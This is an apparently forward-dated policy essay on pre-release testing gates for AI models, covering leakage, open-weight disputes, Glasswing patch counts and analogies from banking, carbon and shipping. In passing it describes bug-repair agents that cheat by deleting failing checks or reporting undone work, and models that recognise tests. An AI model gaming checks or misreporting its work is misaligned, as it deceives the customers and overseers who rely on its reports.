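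Researchers could estimate part of $q$ by running the same model with and without a deployer's safeguards and comparing how much harm gets through. Comparing real incidents would be harder, because a company can count the abuse it catches on its own servers, but nobody knows how often people use private copies or what for. So $q$ is probably well above 1 when attackers move from a monitored service to an equally capable open model, but nobody can say with confidence whether $rq$ is also well above 1.

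### Losing the lead

Critics also argue that a gate may cause careful developers to lose the lead that lets them set norms. In April 2026, the first model that could take over AISI's simulated network was developed by a company willing to hold it back. If a developer committed to publishing its models' weights had built such a model first, defenders would have had no head start on attackers.

A gate that slows only careful developers makes that order of arrival more likely. A single 30-day review is short compared with America's lead over China, so this argument counts more against long or recurring delays.

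### False assurance

People may also check an agent less carefully after it passes a test. Suppose that 10 of every 100 bug-repair agents cheat, and that customers who inspect the repairs catch 90% of the damage. The remaining damage equals what one cheating agent would do unchecked. Suppose a gate with full coverage then blocks eight of the ten cheating agents, and none of those eight reach customers another way. If customers take a pass as proof of honesty and stop inspecting, the other two do their full damage, twice as much as before the gate.

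A weak gate does net harm at a much lower level of complacency. If it removes only 28% of harmful variants, as in the earlier example where half of the blocked variants return, it does net harm once complacency raises the share of damage that customers miss from 10% to more than about 14%.

*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives several reasons why a pass may mean less than customers think. Further training can undo a model's safeguards for as little as $200, tools added after the test can give the model new abilities, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. CFG's evidence is a few years old, but the more recent findings on test awareness strengthen the last point. CFG concludes that testing is necessary but not sufficient, and wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to develop.

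Evaluators could reduce the problem by publishing what they tested and how rare a fault would have to be for them to miss it. The American framework is secret, so a bank that hears that a model has been through federal review might assume that the reviewers checked its honesty, although the review concerns national security.

### Few developers, most of the danger

Supporters of partial gates reply that coverage should be weighted by potential damage. Since AISI began tracking hacking ability in 2023, the most capable models in its tests have always been closed ones, which few companies can build. If these companies make a tenth of all harmful release attempts but account for 60% of the potential damage, a gate that covers only them, with $d = 0.8$, $r = 0.5$ and $q = 1$, would remove 4% of harmful variants but 24% of the potential damage.

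The advantage lasts only until other developers catch up, so its value depends largely on what defenders do in the meantime. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without safeguards.

### What defenders did with the head start

Project Glasswing was an attempt to use that time. From April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), predicted that many companies would soon have equally capable models and said that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse.

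The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has been much slower to benefit. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of flaws that its models have found there. On November 2 it stood as follows:

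| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

A week later, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gave a less favorable count. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that had reached maintainers. Only 15 of the fixes were new since September, and Garrity concluded that fixes had stalled.

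Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains most of the difference between 217 and 629. The 629 figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, while the 217 figure includes only ledger entries marked "fixed". Neither includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly repair in their own products. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

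The broader count doesn't support the claim that fixes have stalled. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 421 patches on Anthropic's dashboard in early September, so maintainers patched another 208 in about eight weeks. That is still far too slow, because at 26 a week they would need more than three years to patch the other 4,458 reported flaws, whereas AISI's lag is 4 to 7 months.

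But many of those reports will never need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he reviewed, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Claude also tends to overstate severity. It rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

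Human work is the slow part of fixing flaws. Anthropic's outside reviewers can't keep up with its models, and by May some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Once a patch is released, it protects users only after they install it.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that attackers have exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers would also be expected to exploit few of the flaws if defenders had found them first, so the figure can't show which explanation is right.

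Companies that own their code can patch flaws much faster than open-source maintainers. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. But Opus 4.7 was already on general sale, so those patches are not a benefit of withholding Mythos Preview.

Preparation lowers $q$, because a displaced model does less damage when some of its targets are no longer vulnerable. In the example with $r = 0.3$ and $q = 4$, defenders would have to remove a sixth of the potential damage for the gate to break even. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws by November. If all the flaws were equally useful to attackers, that would lower $q$ to 3.5 and total harm from 1.11 to 1.03, so the gate would still do slightly more harm than good. The example's inputs are invented, but the calculation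 suggests that paying people to check and write patches could matter as much to a gate's value as improving its tests.

### The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

The American debate over restricting open models intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a much lower price. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories.

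The industry's main reply was Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24. More than 270 organizations eventually signed it, including Nvidia, Google and Meta. OpenAI also signed, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported on July 22 that the company was warning policymakers about powerful open models.

The letter argues that open models let start-ups, universities and hospitals build on advanced AI without paying top prices or depending on one supplier, and that organizations keep control of their data when they run their own models. It also argues that open models help security, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and outside researchers can find faults in a model they can inspect. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but warns that premature restrictions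 could "drive innovation overseas".

Others stress the independence that open models give their users. AISI notes that no provider can change or withdraw an open model that people depend on, and that some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires the weights. Mozilla cites farmers in East Africa who use a small model on their phones to diagnose cassava disease offline. A lobbyist for start-ups, quoted in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies".

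Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei set out its position three days later. He opposed a ban on open-weight models as a category and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Quartz (2026). But he wanted mandatory safety tests for all capable models, open or closed. He also doubted that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using common materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. A few months' delay would allow very little preparation, so the case for partial gates is weaker in biology than in software.

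Both sides have money at stake. Axios observed that closed-model companies gain if governments scrutinise their open competitors. Nvidia and the cloud companies that signed the letter sell the computing power that open models run on.

Their positions are closer than the quarrel suggested. The letter supports rigorous evaluation, and Amodei doesn't want a ban, but they differ over what should happen when an open model fails a test. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but nobody can recall a published model, even after its harm has been demonstrated. Amodei would instead let vetted defenders use dangerous models without giving them the weights. By August, according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic was offering to scan business customers' code with Mythos 5 and give them the findings without access to the model. That answers much of the letter's point about defense,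 but not its points about competition or privacy, since customers still have to trust Anthropic with their code.

The US government chose not to restrict open models. Its August testing framework left them out, though Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that they might face review later if their abilities jumped. In September a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) confirmed that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist, and described narrower measures instead, such as bans on government purchases.

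That choice leaves the American gate on closed models, where displacement is likely to do the most damage. Users who can't get a closed model may turn to an unmonitored open one, so $q$ is high. If a gate instead held back an American open model and people downloaded a Chinese one, $q$ would be close to 1, because neither developer can monitor its users. That gate might achieve little if the Chinese model were just as capable, but it would be unlikely to increase misuse.

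### Facts and values in the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether broad access helps attackers or defenders more, how large $r$ and $q$ are, and whether American restrictions would move development abroad or merely slow it. The answer to the first question may differ between hacking and biology. Amodei says that rigorous testing before release should settle it, and the letter's signatories could accept that without giving up their other arguments.

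Better data would not settle who should bear the burden of proof in the meantime. Requiring evidence of safety before publication will hold back some harmless models, while restricting models only after evidence of harm will allow some dangerous ones to be published, which cannot be undone. Which mistake is worse depends on how someone weighs everyday benefits to many people against a small chance of catastrophe.

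People also value control differently. A hospital may want to keep patient records on its own computers even if a monitored service would be safer for everyone else. Someone who sees control of advanced AI by a few companies as itself a serious danger may reasonably accept more misuse to avoid it. The letter counts American leadership as a benefit, but that will matter less to a reader in Kenya or Brazil who wants a good model that nobody can switch off.

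## What makes failing a test costly for a design wherever it is deployed?

If a design fails a gate in one country and spreads just as fast everywhere else, the gate has barely reduced its fitness. Nobody has directly measured how much of what an AI gate blocks gets deployed by another route. Economists have measured the equivalent in banking and climate policy, where they call it *leakage*, and port inspectors have long dealt with shipowners who choose their regulator by choosing which country's flag to fly. These cases give some idea of how large displacement ($r$) can be and what lowers it.

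### Bank loans that moved to foreign branches

Banks must hold a minimum amount of capital, mostly shareholders' money, against their loans. From 1998 to 2007, Britain's financial regulator set a separate minimum for each bank, between 8% and 23% of its risk-weighted assets, and changed it from time to time. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) compared 104 banks under these rules with 173 British branches of foreign banks. The branches followed their home countries' rules, which typically required only 8%.

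The regulator based its decisions more on how a bank was organized and how well its systems worked than on its loans. A new requirement was therefore unlikely to be a response to the bank's lending, so the researchers could treat it almost as an experiment. They looked at what each branch did when higher requirements made regulated banks in the same sectors lend less.

When regulated banks' lending growth fell by one percentage point, the branches' growth rose by about three. But the average branch lent only £0.63 billion a quarter, compared with £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank. Adjusting for the size and number of lenders gives the leakage:

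$$3.0 \times \frac{0.63}{9.5} \times \frac{173}{104} \approx 0.33.$$

The branches replaced about a third of the lost lending. Aiyar and colleagues consider this a lower bound, since borrowers could also borrow abroad or sell bonds. Even so, a displacement of 0.33 is far below the 0.64 at which harmful variants began to spread in the worked example.

The business that regulated banks lost went to the lenders with the lightest rules. Other regulated banks did not noticeably take it over, probably because their own requirements averaged 11%. If AI users behave similarly, the people a gate turns away will tend to end up with the least careful provider, where they may do more harm.

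Changing the legal form of the foreign banks wouldn't have stopped the leakage. In a companion paper, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) found that much of it came from competition between banks, as well as transfers within banking groups. They concluded that regulators in different countries would have to cooperate.

The comparison with software is too optimistic in one respect. A bank branch can replace a rival only as quickly as it can find money for the extra loans and people who can judge the borrowers, while a published model can serve another million users as soon as somebody supplies the computers.

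### Carbon emissions that moved abroad

Under an emissions trading system, companies need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, so production and its emissions may move to places without such a system. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies of this problem, known as carbon leakage. In the 25 modeling studies that gave comparable figures, leakage averaged 27% of the emissions saved, but estimates ranged from -8% to 90%.

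Studies of what companies actually did found that emissions trading systems had no statistically significant effect on trade in goods, perhaps partly because the EU had given vulnerable industries many free permits. But they did find that companies shifted investment to places outside the systems, even under China's pilot systems, where permits cost only about $5 a tonne on average.

For AI, this suggests watching where companies start new laboratories and train their next models, as well as where they sell existing ones.

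In the models that Chen and colleagues compared, covering another ten percentage points of world emissions lowered the leakage rate by nearly five percentage points. In one of the studies, estimated leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts. If AI gates worked the same way, raising coverage from 0.7 to 0.8 in the example with $r = 0.5$ would also cut $r$ to about 0.45. The gate would then remove 35% of harmful variants per round instead of 28%, partly because of the wider coverage itself and partly because of the lower $r$.

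Leakage can also be negative. Companies covered by the emissions trading systems in Tokyo and neighboring Saitama also reduced emissions at facilities that the rules didn't cover. Similarly, a model made safer for one country and sold everywhere would reduce risk in the other countries too.

The EU now charges importers of goods such as steel and cement for the carbon emitted in making them, unless the country of origin has its own carbon price. PIK's *How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026) describes a model of this policy by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and others. It covers 43 countries and assumes a price of $100 a tonne:

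| Policy | World emissions avoided per year | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| EU carbon price alone | 305 million tonnes | 40% |
| With the charge on imports | 399 million tonnes | 15% |
| With other countries' responses | 691 million tonnes | Not reported |

The charge itself saves an extra 94 million tonnes. Another 292 million come from Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which adopt their own carbon prices to avoid paying it. Most of the savings in the model therefore come from other governments changing their policies. China, the largest emitter, would join only if the price were below $20. These are simulated results, and the exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions.

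A border charge is harder to apply to AI models than to cement. Customs officers can weigh a shipment of cement, but a model can be downloaded from abroad, and officers cannot tell which model was used to write imported software.

### Ships that change their flags

A ship must follow the safety laws of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can often pick a country that enforces its laws badly. Ports responded by inspecting foreign ships themselves. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, 27 countries (Canada and 26 in Europe) share the work. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found faults in 9,879 of these inspections, detained the ship in 688, and banned 19 ships from the region's ports.

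The members publish the results for every ship and rank the flags on a white, grey or black list. Over three years, inspectors detained ships flying Norway's flag in 23 of 1,742 inspections, and ships flying Cameroon's in 44 of 138. Ports use a flag's record to decide which ships to inspect, so a careless owner makes inspection more likely for every ship under the same flag.

Inspection seems to improve the ships that go through it. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, analyzed 874 repeat inspections in Swedish data and found 63% fewer faults at the next inspection. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, because a ship inspected in an unusually bad state will tend to look better the next time.

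Some shipowners try to avoid scrutiny. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, studied 7,500 vessels over six years and found that ships in worse condition were more likely to change flags. A new flag may lower a ship's chance of inspection, but the port can still inspect it. A rule is therefore harder to escape if it is enforced where a product is used than if it is enforced where the product's owner is registered.

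Ships that never enter port escape inspection. Paris MoU warns of substandard vessels that pass through members' coastal waters without stopping, and of false flags and forged certificates. According to the trade publication TradeWinds, a study found that over 70% of ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected that year. Inspections may be the reason other ships avoided accidents, so this finding doesn't show that they fail. But a follow-up study suggested that better risk predictions could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss.

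A detained ship earns nothing, and its owner can't quickly replace it. If a regulator seizes one copy of a model, all the others keep working. Regulators also have no routine opportunity to inspect a model that someone downloads and runs privately, just as port inspectors have none to inspect a ship that never docks.

### Access to a large market

A government with a large market can make passing a test a condition of selling there. The condition applies to any foreign developer who wants those customers, and may also affect what the developer sells elsewhere if one compliant version is cheaper to maintain than two. Political scientists call this the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung (2022) argued that parts of the EU's AI rules would probably spread this way, and that other governments would probably copy some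 of them.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports only a weak version of this claim. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that the EU's data protection law spread because companies had to rebuild their systems for storing and processing data, and then had no reason to keep a laxer system for other countries. AI companies can often avoid such rebuilding by preparing separate paperwork for Europe or launching there late.

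Other governments have adopted the EU's vocabulary more readily than its binding duty to evaluate models. The term "general-purpose AI" entered regulation through the EU's AI Act, but Schwab and colleagues found that most definitions of it appear in strategies and guidance, where they have little legal force.

The Brussels effect is still most plausible for frontier models, because their developers may have to change the model itself to reduce a risk. But the rules can shape a model only if developers know them early enough. The release records can't show whether any company has changed a model worldwide because of the Act.

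The Act also covers some products built on other people's models. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applicants, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, explains that this follows the EU's approach to product safety, in which the provider completes an assessment, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark instead of asking a public authority for permission. A hiring tool built on a downloaded Chinese model would be covered even if the model's developer ignored the Act.

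Arbitrage is also possible within a single market. Regulators help companies test products in national "sandboxes", and Ahern warns that companies may shop around among these if member states run them differently. Someone who runs a downloaded model privately sells nothing and has no reason to use any of these procedures.

### Cloud companies and chips

Most organizations that train or run large models rent the computers they use. A government could require the cloud companies that own these computers to identify their customers, keep records and refuse service for a design that had failed a test. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals to give cloud companies this role. Such a requirement could reach a foreign developer with no office in the country, as long as the developer or its customers rented computers there.

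Checking training is easier than checking use, because a training run is one long job for one identifiable customer. A cloud company that runs finished models handles enormous numbers of small requests, many from other programs, and inspecting them intrudes on users' privacy. The computing thresholds in current laws apply only to training. Ansari points out that a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations, which is below every threshold, might match one trained with $10^{26}$ if it used much more computing on each answer.

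Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and found that the technology needed for fifteen of them was already in commercial use. The ratings assume that the deployer cooperates. None of the twenty was adequate against a determined state. Further training can remove controls built into a model, but controls run by the hosting company can survive it, which is a good reason to have the company run some of them.

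A person with enough suitable computers can avoid the cloud. This is easy with a small model, but the largest open-weight models need expensive equipment, so a cloud rule would still affect many of their users. The rule's effect will weaken as developers fit more ability into models that run on a laptop.

### Sites where people share models

Hugging Face and similar sites could refuse to host a model until its developer submitted test results, or remove one that had failed. This would affect hobbyists and small companies anywhere, since they usually download models from a few well-known places. Blocking one model could also limit the many variants that would be fine-tuned from it. In the Hugging Face data on models that handle images, three parent models accounted for nearly half of the recorded fine-tuning.

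A site would have to act quickly, because most copying happens in a burst soon after release. Removing a model a year later would leave existing copies in use, and their owners could upload them elsewhere. Copies are also hard to recognize once someone has renamed, compressed or slightly retrained them.

Removal would therefore do more to reduce casual use than to stop a determined attacker. Casual use is most of the problem with the bug-repair agent, because few companies would search obscure websites for an agent that deletes failing checks. But one determined user of a model that helps build biological weapons may be enough to cause a disaster.

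Strict rules on one site could also drive developers to a rival site that keeps worse records. Regulators would then find it harder to trace which variants came from a failed design.

### Buyers and insurers

A hospital or bank can require a test result from every supplier, whatever country the supplier comes from. Unlike a legal gate, this directly lowers the growth advantage of harmful variants, $s$. Suppose that buyers of a quarter of all new agents refuse any that have failed a test, and the test catches 80% of harmful ones. Harmful variants lose a fifth of their new deployments, which exactly cancels a 25% growth advantage:

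$$1.25 \times (1 - 0.25 \times 0.8) = 1.$$

This assumes vendors don't replace the lost sales by selling to less demanding customers. Buyers also need results they can read and compare, like the record ports publish for each ship.

Insurers could use lower premiums to influence businesses that don't know what to ask for, provided they don't exclude AI from their policies altogether. Neither buyers nor insurers can pressure someone who runs a downloaded model at home and needs no customers or insurance.

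### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed combining several of these pressures. Governments would set up an International AI Organization to agree on minimum standards and check whether each country enforces them. The organization would certify countries, and national regulators would oversee companies. The proposal covers only civilian AI and borrows from the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering prevention.

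Member countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting advanced chips and models to those countries. A developer would then gain little by moving to a country with lax rules, because its products would lose access to the members' markets.

Trade restrictions usually suffer from a free-rider problem because every country wants the rules enforced but would rather leave the costly enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. But if a large market left, others might follow, and the agreement could unravel.

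Their example of a national licensing system has three parts:

- Developers would submit their plans before training any model with more than, say, $10^{24}$ operations, and regulators would control access to the finished model.
- Companies that train large models would need a license, which would depend on their security and past compliance.
- Data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need one, and could not serve unlicensed developers.

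In the two-market model, such a system would mainly reduce the inflow $m$. Cutting the inflow from 5% to 1% of the gated market per round would lower the harmful share there from 6.7% to 1.3%, even if the tests did not improve. Restrictions on chips could also slow development outside the gated market.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect export controls to need further development. Tracing AI through a supply chain would be even harder. A car company might use an uncertified model to write some of its code, and a customs officer inspecting the car would not see that. A downloaded model would escape the import rule unless its user rented computers from a licensed data center.

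No such organization exists, and the politics of creating one are also difficult. Governments with leading AI companies would worry that inspectors might pass secrets to rivals, which is one reason the proposal leaves inspections of companies to national regulators. Countries without such companies would worry about having no say in the rules. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group and adding members later. That could work if the group included most of the world's customers and chip suppliers, but the US government currently rejects mandatory licensing even at home.

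### Joint tests and talks with China

Government testers have made more progress than diplomats. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the company's promised deadline for publishing the weights. They ran only some hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack networks.

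This shows that two governments can agree on a test and apply it quickly to a foreign model. The results could warn defenders, but neither institute had the power to delay the release of the weights. If cloud companies, model-sharing sites or large buyers agreed to act on such results, failing the test could hurt a developer outside both governments' authority. If governments also recognized each other's results, developers would not have to repeat tests in every country, which would reduce the burden on careful ones.

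After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control.

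The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

None of these announcements sets a test or a threshold, so they have not yet changed coverage or displacement. The incident channel could still be useful, because if developers in one country learned of a dangerous fault from developers in the other, they could check their own models for it before release.

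### Rules that developers know before training

A test of a finished model can only sort designs that already exist. By then the company has paid for the training and wants to earn the money back, and somebody could steal or publish the trained parameters. If developers know beforehand which behavior will fail, they may never build a design that has it. In Price's equation, a test acts through the selection term, while a rule known in advance can also change what developers pass on to the next generation.

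In the example where half of the blocked variants came back, 72 of 100 attempted harmful releases ended up in use. Suppose that a clear rule, published early, leads the covered developers to abandon half of their 70 harmful designs before training, and that nobody else picks them up. The gate then tests the other 35 and blocks 28, of which 14 stay out permanently. The remaining 21 end up in use, along with the 30 that never face the gate, for a total of 51 instead of 72.

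Early notice also gives developers time to train for the test. If this lowers the detection rate from 80% to 50%, about 56 harmful variants end up in use, which is still an improvement. But if developers train for the test and abandon nothing, the number rises to more than 82, so early notice makes matters worse. A regulator should therefore publish the conduct it forbids and the consequences, but keep the test scenarios private.

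Regulators have to write rules before they know what the next models will do, so a rule about a specific technique could be obsolete by the time training ends. Rules about conduct, such as a ban on agents that report work they haven't done, should last longer because they apply to any design.

Advance notice matters most for the developers that others copy. If a small company abandons a design, it may make little difference, but a popular open-weight model passes its behavior on to many models built from it, which will never go through a gate. A regulator with limited staff could do a lot of good by reviewing the training plans of a few widely copied developers.

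### Conditions for changing which designs spread

The following conditions make a gate more likely to reduce the fitness of harmful designs everywhere. Each affects one quantity in the threshold formula, and the verdicts are for December 2026.

- Developers want access to the gated market too much to give it up ($c$). Met for the leading American companies, which all sell in both the United States and Europe.
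- Most attempts to release harmful variants have to pass a test that can stop them ($c$). Unmet. Informal American reviews cover hacking ability in the newest closed models, but they leave out open-weight models and most kinds of bad conduct.
- The tests catch most harmful variants, including ones that recognize a test ($d$). Partly met. The best developers test extensively, but rare faults and awareness of testing remain serious problems.
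- A design that fails in one country has trouble reaching users through another ($r$). Unmet. National institutes can test together, but no agreement obliges anyone to act on the result.
- Cloud companies and model-sharing sites turn away failed designs ($r$). Unmet. They have no common list of failures to work from.
- Buyers can identify agents that have passed and prefer them ($s$). Partly met. Customers do avoid agents that visibly damage their work, but they rarely see official test results.
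- Developers know what will fail before they begin training, so they have less reason to copy a harmful design ($s$). Partly met. The EU has published its rules, while the American framework is secret.
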